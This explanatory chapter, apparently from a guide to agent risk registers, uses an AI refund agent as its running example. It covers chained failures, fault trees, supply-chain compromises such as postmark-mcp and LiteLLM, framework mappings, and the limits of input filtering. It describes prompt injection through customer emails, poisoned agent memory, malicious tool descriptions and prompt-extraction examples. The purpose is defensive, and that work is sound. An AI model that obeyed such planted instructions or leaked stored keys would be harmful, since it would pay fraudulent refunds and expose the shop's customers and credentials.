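*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers on agent security and groups the risks into seven categories. It describes how these risks lead to one another in three stages. The first stage is exposure to untrusted sources, such as web pages, stored memories and outside tools. This exposure makes the model more likely to fail by following the wrong instructions, letting data flow where it shouldn't, or making things up. These failures then lead to leaked data, unauthorised actions or exhausted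 resources. The paper traces EchoLeak through all three stages.

Design choices can make each stage worse. Adding outside data, memory and tools increases the agent's exposure. Letting the model decide its own sequence of steps allows its errors to spread further, and access to sensitive data or powerful actions increases the harm at the end. The refund agent has all of these features. Removing its long-term memory would eliminate one entry point for problems, and removing its payment tool would limit the damage from every chain that ends in a refund.

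The survey has no figures for how often one risk leads to another. All six of its attack vectors assume an adversary, but a chain can start at the second stage, with a mistake by the model, and the later links still apply. Kim and colleagues themselves note that agents act on what they hallucinate.

### Linked rows for the refund agent

Suppose the shop adds a second agent to manage stock. Whenever the refund agent records a refund, the stock agent treats the item as returned and puts it back on sale. This works until the tracking supplier changes the meaning of "received" from "the shop's warehouse has the parcel" to "the carrier's depot has the parcel".

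Most of these parcels reach the warehouse a few days later. Some never do, but the shop has already refunded the customers and the stock agent has already listed the items. When another customer buys one of the missing items, the shop has to cancel the order. The refund agent returns that customer's money and adds a $10 voucher, as the policy requires. The stock agent treats this refund as a return and lists the missing item again.

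Every step passes its own check. The first refund is below the shop's limit and has a "received" status, the stock agent has a refund record, and the second customer is owed a refund. If 50 parcels worth $40 each go missing, the shop loses $2,000 on the first refunds. If each missing item then sells once a week, four weeks of vouchers cost another $2,000.

Separate rows would divide this between the payments team, the warehouse and customer service, and each might consider its share too small to investigate. A "follows" field keeps the rows connected:

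| Row | Risk | Trigger | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| R6 | Refund agent pays a refund that the policy does not allow | Supplier changes the meaning of "received" | None |
| R7 | Stock agent lists an item that the shop does not have | New refund record | R6 or R8 |
| R8 | Shop cancels an order and pays a refund and a voucher | Item missing from the shelf | R7 |

R7 follows both R6 and R8, which reveals the loop. Correcting the tracking status would stop new cases from entering the loop, but the items already in it would keep cycling. To remove them, the shop has to correct the stock count and stop the stock agent from treating every refund as a return. Someone looking only at R8 might cut the voucher to $5, which would halve the cost of each cycle, but the loop would continue.

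The links also suggest a better way to monitor refunds. No single refund looks suspicious, but the monthly number of refunds for returned goods should roughly match the number of parcels the warehouse scans. The comparison has to use the warehouse's own scans, because the stock agent's count is derived from the refunds and would match them exactly.

### A fault tree for the same loss

Linked rows show the order of events, but they are less good at showing which conditions must occur together. A fault tree can show this. In Safety Margins, Politano recommends starting from a risk event and working backwards to the triggers, permission gaps and control failures that must all be present. The method resembles MATRA's attack trees, but a branch can end in an accident as well as an attack.

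For the stock agent's first false listing, the tree could look like this:

- **Stock agent lists an item that the shop does not have.** All of these must be true:
  - The refund agent has paid for a return that never reached the warehouse. Both of these must be true:
    - The agent has treated the parcel as returned, for any one of these reasons:
      - The supplier has changed the meaning of "received".
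      - An attacker controls the supplier's server and sends a false result.
      - The model has misread a correct result.
    - Nobody has compared the result with the warehouse's scans.
  - The stock agent treats a refund as proof of a return.
  - Nobody checks the shelf before the item goes on sale.

The tree shows an attack, a supplier's change to a definition and a model's mistake side by side. A scan check would guard against all three, but a prompt injection filter would do nothing about the supplier's change.

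It also helps with rough estimates. Suppose 50 returns a month have the wrong status. A scan check that catches 90% of them would leave five, and a shelf check that catches 80% of those would leave one. This estimate holds only if the checks fail independently. If both rely on the same warehouse database, a single outage could let all 50 through, so the team should note on the tree which systems each check depends on.

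A fault tree usually leaves out the order of events, and it can't easily show a loop such as the one between R7 and R8. Drawing one for every row would also take more time than most small teams have. The shop could use a "follows" field throughout the register and draw fault trees only for events that several rows lead to, starting with wrongful refunds.

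## Recording suppliers and components, compared with software supply-chain frameworks

The tracking supplier's new definition of "received" did so much damage partly because nobody at the shop had written down the old one. To catch such changes, a team needs a list of the agent's components alongside its risk register. The list records who supplies each component, which version the team approved and how the team would detect a change. OWASP's lists have one entry each for suppliers, ASI04 in one and T17 in the other. These entries can remind a team to consider supplier risks, but they don't provide enough detail for an inventory.

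### What the refund agent depends on

The company that runs the language model is the most obvious supplier. The refund agent sends text to that company's servers and gets text back, so the shop never holds a copy of the model and can't inspect it for changes. If the shop downloaded a model instead, it could keep the file unchanged, but it would depend on whoever trained the model and whoever hosted the download.

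Packages are ready-made code that developers install from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Many packages install others, so a developer who installs one may get dozens. Suppose the refund agent uses LiteLLM, a real package that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026.

Some MCP servers are packages that a team installs on its own computers, where it can keep a particular version. Others, like the shop's tracking service, run on the supplier's computers, where the team can't choose the version.

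Skills and prompt templates are also suppliers' products, although they are mostly plain language. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A prompt template is reusable text with blanks for the details. A malicious sentence in either one reaches the model as part of its instructions, so the model may be even more likely to follow it than one in a customer's email.

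Retrieved documents are whatever the agent looks up while it works, such as the returns policy, its saved notes and the tracking results. For these documents, the register's supplier field should name only parties the shop has chosen to rely on. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "runtime supplier" for an attacker who publishes data or tools that an agent picks up during its work. That definition makes sense in a theory of attacks, but in the register it would count a fraudster who emails the shop as a supplier.

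### Supply chains that form while the agent runs

Developers of ordinary software choose its components before anyone uses it. An agent can acquire new ones in the middle of a task. Jiang and colleagues compare the two kinds of supply chain:

| | Fixed when developers build the software | Assembled while the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| When the choice happens | During building or deployment | While the model is working |
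| Components | Libraries and compiled programs | Text in the model's input, outside interfaces and tools |
| Shape | One direction, from supplier to user | Loops, because an agent's output can become a later input |
| What attackers exploit | Flaws in code | The way the model interprets language |
| Source | Verified vendors | Whatever the agent consults |

Their example is a travel agent that has to book a flight to Berlin and a hotel near a conference. It searches the web and reads a blog post claiming that one hotel offers a corporate discount through a booking interface. The agent then downloads and runs the Python library the post recommends. When the company deployed the agent, nobody there had vetted the blog or the library.

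Jiang and colleagues divide attacks on tools into three phases. In discovery, the agent picks the wrong tool, perhaps because an attacker wrote a description that closely matches common requests. Models also generate plausible names for nonexistent packages, which attackers can then register. In implementation, the agent picks the right tool but loads malicious code. In invocation, the tool and its code are genuine, but the attacker influences what the agent uses the tool to do.

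The paper's table of defences places signed bills of materials and SLSA, a specification for tracing software to its source, only in the implementation phase. For discovery, the paper recommends a fixed list of approved tools, and for invocation, narrow permissions and a second check on each call. The refund agent already has a fixed list of tools, so discovery is a small problem for the shop, but even a perfect check of the code would not catch a false tracking result or an excessive refund.

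Data can be just as hard to trace. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which altering 0.1% of a document collection let an attack succeed on 70% of the targeted questions. An inventory that lists a "returns policy database" should therefore also show who can edit that database.

The paper reviews other people's research and has no experiments. Its table exaggerates the contrast, since many ordinary packages come from unverified volunteers, and a developer who installs "the latest version" also leaves the choice of code until installation, with no AI involved. Jiang and colleagues want agents to choose tools by cryptographic proof of origin instead of by similar wording. That would stop an impostor, but a supplier with a proven identity can still send a false result.

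### SLSA: tracing a package to its source

SLSA, pronounced "salsa", stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Its version 1.2 marks nine points at which something can go wrong between the people who write software and the people who use it. Each point has a rough equivalent for the refund agent:

| Point | SLSA's example | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | SpySheriff, an "anti-spyware" program that was itself malicious | A tracking company that is dishonest from the start |
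| B. Authoring and reviewing | A contractor for SushiSwap redirected cryptocurrency to themselves | A developer adds a refund exception for a friend |
| C. Source code management | An attacker broke into PHP's code server and added malicious changes | An intruder edits the agent's instructions where the shop stores them |
| D. Build parameters | Somebody published a version of The Great Suspender that did not come from its stated source | A supplier's release comes from a lookalike code repository |
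| E. Build process | An implant added malicious behaviour to every SolarWinds build | A compromised tool alters the agent's software during the build |
| F. Publication | An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious Codecov file | An attacker uploads a package with a stolen password |
| G. Distribution | A researcher ran registry mirrors that could have served malicious packages | The shop downloads a package from a hostile mirror |
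| H. Package selection | An attacker uploaded a package with a name similar to Browserify | A developer installs a fake MCP server |
| I. Usage | Default credentials let an attacker reach sensitive data | The shop never changes a default password |

SLSA doesn't directly address points A, H and I. Its main tool for the others is provenance, a record of who built a package, by what process and from what inputs. SLSA's Build track has four levels. Level 0 has no requirements. At Level 1 the record exists, but anyone can forge it easily. At Level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which makes it possible to detect any tampering that happens after the build. Level 3 also protects against tampering during the build, by preventing builds from influencing one another and keeping the signing key away from the build steps. The user still has to check the record. Version 1.2 has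 a separate track for protecting source code before the build.

For the refund agent, SLSA would be most useful for LiteLLM, the shop's own software and any MCP server the shop runs itself. It would be less useful for the tracking service, because even if the tracking company published a perfect record for its server software, the shop couldn't confirm that this was the software answering its requests.

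A high SLSA level also doesn't mean that the code is good or that its producer is honest. A package's level is independent of the levels of its dependencies, so a Level 3 package can depend on a Level 0 package.

### Bills of materials, NIST's guidance and the attack tree

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. The SLSA documentation compares an SBOM to the ingredients label on food, and SLSA to the hygiene rules that make the label believable. If somebody discovers a malicious package, a company can search its SBOMs to find which systems contain it, including those where it is a dependency of another package. An SBOM can't identify a malicious package that is still undiscovered.

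OWASP's controls for T17 also name AIBOMs and agent SBOMs, which apply the same idea to AI. Two common SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for models and datasets. An agent's list should add its MCP servers, skills, prompt templates and each tool's permissions. However, any such list describes the agent at one moment, so it would show that the refund agent uses the tracking service, but not that the service changed its tool description last night.

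Special Publication 800-161, one of two broader documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers how an organisation manages its suppliers through policies, assessments, contracts and monitoring. Following it, the shop would ask who at the tracking company can change the service, and would require notice before the meaning of a status such as "received" changes. But the shop can't detect a breach from the contract alone, and the volunteers who maintain a free package usually haven't signed one.

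NIST's Secure Software Development Framework gives software producers practices for preparing the organisation, protecting the code, producing secure software and responding to vulnerabilities. These would help the shop protect its own build process and ask LiteLLM better questions. SLSA offers a way to measure progress towards some of these practices. Because the framework is about development, a team can't use it to check whether Tuesday's tracking results are true.

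An attack tree is more useful for finding rows. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) breaks down the goal of getting malicious code into an open-source package that victims download and run into 107 attack vectors. It links the vectors to 94 real incidents and matches them with 33 safeguards. It also includes a survey on how useful and costly the safeguards are, which helps a small team decide where to begin. A later summary, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Martinez, 2023), counts 117 vectors and describes an online tool for exploring them.

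The tree covers attacks from the first code contribution to the package's distribution. Impersonating a well-known package and stealing a maintainer's password are both ways to reach its goal, so it suits LiteLLM and locally installed MCP servers. It doesn't cover attacks that involve no malicious code. For example, if an intruder makes the tracking server report every parcel as "received", the shop loses the money even though it runs the code it meant to run.

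### Signatures and pins

Suppose the tracking company signs its tool descriptions. The signature proves that the company published the text and that nobody altered it in transit. But if a rogue employee adds "send the customer's full address to verify the parcel", the company's systems will sign that too, so somebody at the shop has to read the description before approving it.

Pinning a component means fixing its exact version. A strong pin includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the component's file. The shop can pin the client package that connects the refund agent to the tracking service. This keeps the client's code the same, but the client will still deliver whatever the remote server returns, including a new tool description or a false status.

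A single check at installation would have missed the switched description in the NSA's WhatsApp example. The refund agent's software should hash the descriptions every time it connects and stop if the hash differs from the approved one. The shop can't do this with tracking results, which have to change as parcels move, so it still needs the warehouse's scans for those.

### The postmark-mcp package

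Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In 2025 a package called postmark-mcp was available on npm for connecting agents to it. Postmark was not involved with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the package's developer copied Postmark's code from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name.

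The package worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to the developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025.

The model asked the tool to send an email to one person, the tool added a second recipient, and the model received confirmation that the email had been sent. The agent's own log could look normal, while the email provider's log would include the extra address. This required no prompt injection, so a register with only a "prompt injection" row would not have covered it.

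The size of the theft is uncertain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that about 300 organisations were using the package, sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day to the attacker. ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, so the package can't have had 1,500 a week for long. Koi also has a commercial interest, since it sells a product that vets packages. The code is much better evidence than the estimate, because it shows that one line was enough to copy every message.

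A signature would have proved only that the impostor had published the package. Provenance could have exposed the impersonation, but only to someone who knew the package should come from Postmark's own repository. The simplest check was to look for the package in Postmark's documentation, where it didn't appear. Pinning an earlier version would have prevented the theft, but the user would still have been running an impostor's software. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but installed copies kept working. A team could find those copies with an inventory that has a version column.

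### LiteLLM in March and October 2026

LiteLLM was first compromised through one of its suppliers, the security scanner Trivy. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign back to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy. LiteLLM ran Trivy during its builds, and the compromise exposed a token for publishing on PyPI. On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. A team that lists only the components in its finished product would leave out a scanner like Trivy.

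LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes malware that collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's. The attackers uploaded the packages outside LiteLLM's normal release process. The code on GitHub stayed clean, so a careful review of it would not have revealed the malware.

In their *Incident Report* (2026), PyPI's staff count more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. By comparing this with the usual rate, they estimate that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no pinned version and took the newest. LiteLLM says that people who never chose the package may also have been affected, because an agent framework or MCP server could have installed it for them. Users of its official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) were not affected because that image pins its packages.

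LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measures two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. LiteLLM tells users to check installations between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. A team searching its logs should use this window because it is the longest, and checking a few extra installations takes little work.

LiteLLM then improved its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated test environments, signed Docker images and short-lived publishing credentials to replace the kind of token the attackers had stolen. Seven months later, on 21 October, LiteLLM found that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" a malicious release, version 1.107.0.

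The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's analysis of the cause. In May, somebody put a file containing a master key in a public repository. The team noticed and flagged the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. In October, an attacker used the key to reach an internal system and steal the GitHub credentials of the organisation's owner, then those of two engineers. LiteLLM had just relaxed a rule requiring approval from one locked device, so the attacker could trigger the release as one engineer and approve it as the other.

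The malicious version carried LiteLLM's signature, but its build record named the wrong source repository. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the record for the Docker image listed "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm", which has no hyphen. The image would have passed a signature check, but software that also compared the source with the expected name would have rejected it.

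The main checks would probably have worked as follows:

| Check | postmark-mcp | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | No help, since the impostor could sign | Little help, since LiteLLM began signing images only afterwards | No help, since LiteLLM's pipeline signed the release |
| Provenance from the expected repository | Could expose the impostor | Could expose the direct upload, if users already expected provenance | Could expose the lookalike repository |
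| Earlier version pinned with a hash | Keeps out the malicious version | Keeps out the malicious versions | Keeps out the malicious version |
| Three-day wait before installing | Helps only if somebody finds the attack in time | Keeps out the malicious versions | Keeps out the malicious version |
| SBOM | Finds affected systems afterwards | Finds them, including indirect installations | Finds them, including indirect installations |

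The three-day wait, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, takes little effort and would have worked well against both LiteLLM attacks, because the malicious releases were gone within three hours. It also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that lets those through. Pins can delay fixes too. Help Net Security reports that seven of the agent projects OWASP tracks release updates at least daily, and a team that never updates its pins will end up running software with known flaws.

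PyPI's staff also warn that a list of package names and version numbers is not a proper lock file. A lock file needs a hash for each package as well, so that the installer can reject a package whose contents have changed.

### FINOS's row for a compromised MCP server

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, publishes a catalogue of AI risks. FINOS's *MCP Server Supply Chain Compromise* is unusually complete for a published entry. In the four columns used for the refund agent, it comes out like this:

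| Column | FINOS's content, shortened |
|---|---|
| Risk | MCP server supply chain compromise |
| Description | Agents rely on outside servers for market data, identity checks and risk calculations. Poor vetting, weak monitoring, loose control of updates and dependence on one server make a compromise more likely or more harmful. |
| Attack vector | Compromise of a supplier's server; poisoned updates; malicious insiders; interference with the protocol; redirection of connections to an attacker's server |
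| Impact | Flawed decisions across many customers, breaches of regulations, financial loss, harm to customers and stolen data, possibly for a long time before anyone notices |

The entry's scenarios are easy to adapt to the refund agent. In one, a compromised identity-checking server approves everybody, so fraudulent accounts get through. The refund agent's equivalent is a tracking server that reports every parcel as "received". FINOS also counts reliance on a single server as a risk factor, which applies to a shop that relies only on the tracking company to confirm returns.

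It is too broad for a register row, though. Its title names a cause, and its impacts belong to several different events. The shop would need at least two rows, one for wrongful refunds and one for customer data that reaches an outsider. It would also have to split the vectors because, for example, a signed update wouldn't prevent an attacker from redirecting the agent's connection.

The five vectors also omit three cases that the shop should add. Poisoned updates are the closest match for postmark-mcp, but no vector covers installing an impostor's server in the first place. The entry also doesn't mention hostile instructions in tool descriptions, and it has nowhere to record an honest supplier changing what "received" means.

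### The refund agent's supplier rows

The shop can keep its components in a separate table and use their codes in the register's supplier field, so it doesn't have to repeat a supplier's details in every risk row. Some versions in the table are commit identifiers, which each refer to one exact state of a code repository. PyPI recommends these over version tags for build tools, because somebody can move a tag to different code.

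| Component | Supplier | Version | How it loads | What it can reach | How the shop would notice a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1. Language model | Model company | Exact dated version | Remote call on every run | All text in the model's input; requests to any of the agent's tools | The software logs the model name in each response. A new name triggers the refund tests. |
| C2. LiteLLM | BerriAI | 1.106.2, with hash | From a lock file during the build | The model key, all text to and from the model, and anything else on the server | Changes to the lock file need review. The build record must name the right repository. |
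| C3. Security scanner | Open-source project | Commit identifier | Runs during each build | The shop's code and any keys available to the build | Changes to the identifier need review. |
| C4. Tracking MCP server | Tracking company | None the shop can verify; hash of the approved tool descriptions | Remote connection in each session | Parcel numbers and the model's input | The software compares the hash at every connection. Staff compare results with warehouse scans daily. |
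| C5. Payment interface | Payment company | Interface version | Remote call for each refund | Refunds on existing orders | The payment company gives notice. Staff compare refunds with bank records daily. |
| C6. Instructions and returns policy | The shop | Commit identifier | From the shop's repository during the build | The model's input on every run | A developer and the head of payments review each change. |

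The agent has no skills yet. If developers add one, they need to give it its own row, review its full text and note any scripts it can run.

"What it can reach" is easy to fill in too narrowly. For LiteLLM, which passes text to a model, entering only "model key" would leave out other credentials on the same server. Help Net Security reports that the October malware ran whenever Python started on an affected system, even if no program used LiteLLM. It looked for cloud credentials, saved browser logins and the keys of other AI tools. If the refund agent's payment key sits on the same server, LiteLLM can reach it. Moving that key to a separate payment program, as the shop considered for R1 and R5, would remove it from the cell.

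The remote components need a different check from the installed ones because suppliers can change how the remote ones behave without changing a model's name or a tool description. The shop should therefore run its test refunds on a schedule as well as after each announced change.

Two risk rows then use the component codes:

| Risk | Description | Attack vector | Impact | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
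| Agent's server sends stored keys to an outsider | Code in an installed package can read every key on the server. | Malicious release of LiteLLM. The attacker needs control of its release process or publishing credentials. | The attacker issues refunds or runs AI models at the shop's expense. | C2 |
| Agent pays a refund that the policy does not allow | The agent treats the status "received" as proof that the warehouse has the parcel. | None needed. The tracking company changes what the status means. | The shop loses the refunded amount and the goods. | C4 |

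The impact in row C2 could come quickly. According to The Vanguard USA, the October attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours to see which AI models they gave access to.

If LiteLLM announces another malicious release, the shop can look up C2, compare the version and search its installation logs for the affected hours. If the malicious version ran, the attacker may already have the keys, so the shop needs to replace the keys listed in the "what it can reach" cell as well as remove the release. Each key's entry in the register should stay open until the key's owner confirms that the old key no longer works, since LiteLLM's own team flagged a leaked key in May and an attacker was still able to use it in October.

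## Mapping rows to application-security frameworks

Leaked keys and payment accounts with excessive permissions are old problems, and most companies already have people and tools for them. Vulnerability scanners report weaknesses by CWE number, and monitoring teams label alerts with ATT&CK techniques. If the refund agent's rows include the same codes, those people can use the rows without first learning OWASP's agent lists. The codes can go in the register's category field, next to "ASI01" and "T6".

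### What each framework classifies

The older frameworks classify different kinds of thing, so a row can match one of them closely and another hardly at all.

| Framework | What one entry is | Edition in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for web applications | A broad category of risk | 2025 |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | A type of weakness in software or hardware | 5.0 |
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | One flaw in one product | Grows daily |
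| ATT&CK | A technique that attackers use against computer systems | Version 20 |
| ATLAS | A technique that attackers use against AI systems | 2026.07 |
| STRIDE | A type of threat, named after what the attacker does | No editions |

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains CWE, CVE, ATT&CK and ATLAS.

EchoLeak can be mapped to all six frameworks. CVE-2025-32711 identifies the flaw in Copilot, and the CWE code in its record gives the type of weakness. In the web Top 10, EchoLeak would fall under Injection. ATT&CK and ATLAS describe the attacker's steps, such as planting the instruction and getting the data out. In STRIDE, the flaw is classed as information disclosure.

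Two Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in 1999. It is named after six threats, each of which violates a security property (in parentheses): spoofing (authentication), tampering (integrity), repudiation (proof of who did what), information disclosure (confidentiality), denial of service (availability) and elevation of privilege (authorisation). A team checks whether each threat could occur at each point in its system diagram. OWASP says that STRIDE has to be expanded or mapped before it suits AI, and points to MAESTRO, an extension that examines an agent system layer by layer. OWASP chose not to base its own guide on either, partly because a formal method can put off newcomers.

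ATT&CK sorts techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or stealing data. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company systems in version 20, released on 13 October. That version added techniques that target or use AI, so a mapping from last year may lack some of them.

### What ATLAS and CWE contain on agents

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. Techniques have tags for the systems they apply to, including "Agentic AI", and a maturity rating of "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents, which include planting false content in an agent's memory. Chang and colleagues at Cisco compared frameworks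 and gave ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, which is hard to reconcile with the techniques for agents.

CWE has less on agents. Version 5.0 came out on 28 October with 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), and it can now record the phase of AI development in which a weakness arises. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection from April 2026, has 17 entries. Only four are specific to AI: altered inputs that fool recognition systems, unchecked output from generative models, prompt injection, and badly chosen model settings. The other 13, such as a missing authorisation check, are common in ordinary software. None of the 17 covers poisoned memory.

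### Three refund-agent rows in six frameworks

These three rows test the frameworks in different ways:

| Row | Risk | Description | Attack vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Agent pays a refund that the policy does not allow | The model cannot reliably tell the shop's instructions from a customer's text. | Planted instruction in an email to the support address |
| Excess permission | Agent refunds more than the customer paid | The agent's payment key allows refunds of any amount. | None needed. The model misreads $18.00 as $1,800. |
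| Poisoned memory | Agent pays a refund that the policy does not allow | The agent saves text from emails as notes and later treats the notes as policy. | False note planted by an earlier email |

The nearest entries are as follows:

| Framework | Injected instruction | Excess permission | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP web Top 10 | A05 Injection; A01 Broken Access Control | A01 Broken Access Control | A08 Software or Data Integrity Failures, loosely |
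| CWE | CWE-1427 (prompt injection); CWE-1426 (unchecked model output); CWE-862 (missing authorisation) | CWE-250 (unnecessary privileges) | No entry of its own; CWE-1427 and CWE-862 each cover part |
| CVE | None for the shop's own agent | None | None for the shop's own agent |
| ATT&CK | Financial Theft, for the outcome | None | Stored Data Manipulation, loosely |
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection; AI Agent Tool Invocation | None | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
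| STRIDE | Elevation of privilege | None, unless an attacker exploits it | Tampering, then elevation of privilege |

The excess permission most closely matches CWE-250, which covers software that runs with more privilege than it needs, making other weaknesses more harmful. MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250, but that name is a little too broad. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, describes excessive agency as too much functionality, permission or autonomy. A tighter limit on the payment key would fix the CWE-250 weakness, but the shop would still need to apply least agency to deal with the autonomy.

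The best match in ATLAS is for poisoned memory, where the technique describes almost exactly what the fraudster did. CWE has no such entry because a CWE entry would have to name the mistake that let the note in. That mistake could be that nobody checks whether a stranger's email may write to memory, or that the software puts the saved note back into the model's input as if the shop had written it. Both are real weaknesses, and fixing either would help.

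As with the OWASP codes, the injected instruction should stay in one row that lists all three of its CWE entries, even though each suggests a different repair. CWE-1427 suggests changing how the software assembles the model's input, CWE-1426 suggests checking the model's output, and CWE-862 suggests having the payment program check whether this customer is owed this refund.

Even the obvious code, *CWE-1427*, is open to argument. According to MITRE's entry for it, a different code may suit cases where the text comes from a third party that the software should never have trusted, as can happen with indirect prompt injection. In practice, people use CWE-1427 for those cases anyway. For example, vuln.today lists it for CVE-2026-77931, a flaw in MoviePilot, whose agent can pick up hostile instructions from web pages, search results or torrent descriptions. Other records use categories that are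 too broad, which MITRE names as a common problem. EchoLeak's record uses a broader injection category, even though CWE-1427 had been available since November 2024.

These rows have no CVE entries because CVE assigns numbers to flaws in products that other people use, and only the shop runs the refund agent. CVE becomes relevant when the flaw is in something the shop has bought or installed. For example, GCVE's copy of CVE-2024-3303 describes a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a code-hosting service, that exposed the contents of private issues. The entry lists the affected versions, so a shop that uses GitLab can compare them with its component table.

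ATT&CK, ATLAS and STRIDE have no entry for the excess permission because the row has no attacker. The tracking supplier's new definition of "received" fits even worse, since there was no attacker and the code ran as written. For such rows, the category field should be "none". A forced match would be worse than a blank, because an analyst who filters the register for attacks would also get errors such as a misread decimal point.

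### The confused deputy

The confused deputy carries over to AI agents better than any other older idea. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. Operators had given a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) permission to write to a protected directory so it could store usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and when one of them entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

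The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and used it to carry out the user's request. The refund agent has the same problem. It uses one payment key for every customer, so the payment interface accepts the key and pays no matter who asked for the refund. MoviePilot's agent is a more dangerous deputy because a web page it reads can lead it to run any command on the computer with administrator rights.

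The idea is useful because it focuses on permissions, which a team can change even though it mostly can't make the model harder to fool. OWASP recommends least privilege and checking whether the person behind a request is entitled to the action. It also warns that checks on each tool may not be enough. An agent can fetch private data through a permitted tool and then include it in a reply that an outsider reads.

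Hardy's remedy was to pass the user's permission along with the file name, so that the compiler could write only where that user could. This doesn't fit a refund agent well, because customers have no permission to pay themselves refunds, so an agent limited to a customer's permissions could never pay one. The shop wants the agent to act on a stranger's request when the claim is valid. The payment program must therefore check for itself whether the order belongs to the sender, whether the warehouse has scanned the parcel, and whether the amount matches the price.

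Poisoned memory adds a delay between the attack and its effect. If all customers share one set of notes, the person who planted the false note on Monday may have nothing to do with Friday's request, so checking Friday's sender won't reveal the attack. The shop needs to know who wrote the note. A refund caused by the model misreading $18.00 is not a confused-deputy problem, although a price limit in the payment program would stop it too.

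### Why filtering input gives no guarantee

Parameterised queries can separate commands from data because a database language has a fixed grammar. This protection holds for every input, including attacks not yet invented.

Strict input checks can give a similar assurance for a language model, but only when the input has a fixed format. In one example in MITRE's *CWE-1427*, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker types a number followed by an instruction to write a pirate poem about a parrot, and the chatbot writes the poem. The fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits, so that an attacker can't add an instruction.

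The shop can do the same with an order number but not with a complaint. Customers must be free to write what they like, and an honest one might write, "Please ignore my last email and refund the blue jacket instead." A filter that blocks "ignore" would reject her message but accept a fraudster's message that says "disregard". No character or phrase marks where a complaint ends and an instruction begins, because both are ordinary language.

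MITRE's other example is less convincing. An agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its instructions, and a user gets it to reveal the token. MITRE's fix is to add a sentence telling the model to refuse, which MITRE says significantly reduces the risk. That may be true, but the added sentence is only more text that the model may not follow. MITRE's second suggestion, keeping secrets out of the instructions, is much better. MITRE also rates sanitising input as highly effective, which is hard to accept for free-form email. Dehghantanha (2026) reviews research on agent attacks in *SoK* and finds that sanitising text and separating it from instructions help but are not yet reliable.

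The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter and a well-trained model together stop 99% of planted instructions. If each attempt is independent, a fraudster who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Testing can't rule this out, since the same email can produce different results on different runs. MITRE therefore advises running each test several times and repeating the tests whenever the model changes.

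Established application-security defences still apply to the model's output. Dehghantanha treats the model as an untrusted source of code, whose output the surrounding software must check before acting on it. If the refund agent's order lookup builds a database query from the model's output, that query needs parameters, as it would if the input came from a web form. Otherwise, an attacker who can influence the model could use it to carry out an ordinary SQL injection.

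### Are agent risks new?

Some framework maintainers think the novelty of AI vulnerabilities is overstated. MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. It also doubts that the distinction between instructions and data is as fundamental as AI researchers suppose. CWE classifies insecure behaviour, whether it comes from the design, code, settings or data. OWASP's draft scoring system for agents starts from an "Amplification Principle" and describes a "force multiplier", which suggests a similar view that agents make existing flaws worse.

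Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 remote code execution flaws across 11 frameworks for building AI agent systems, and flaws of this kind have existed in software for decades. The LiteLLM attacks used stolen credentials. A tighter limit on the payment key would be sound advice for any program that handles money.

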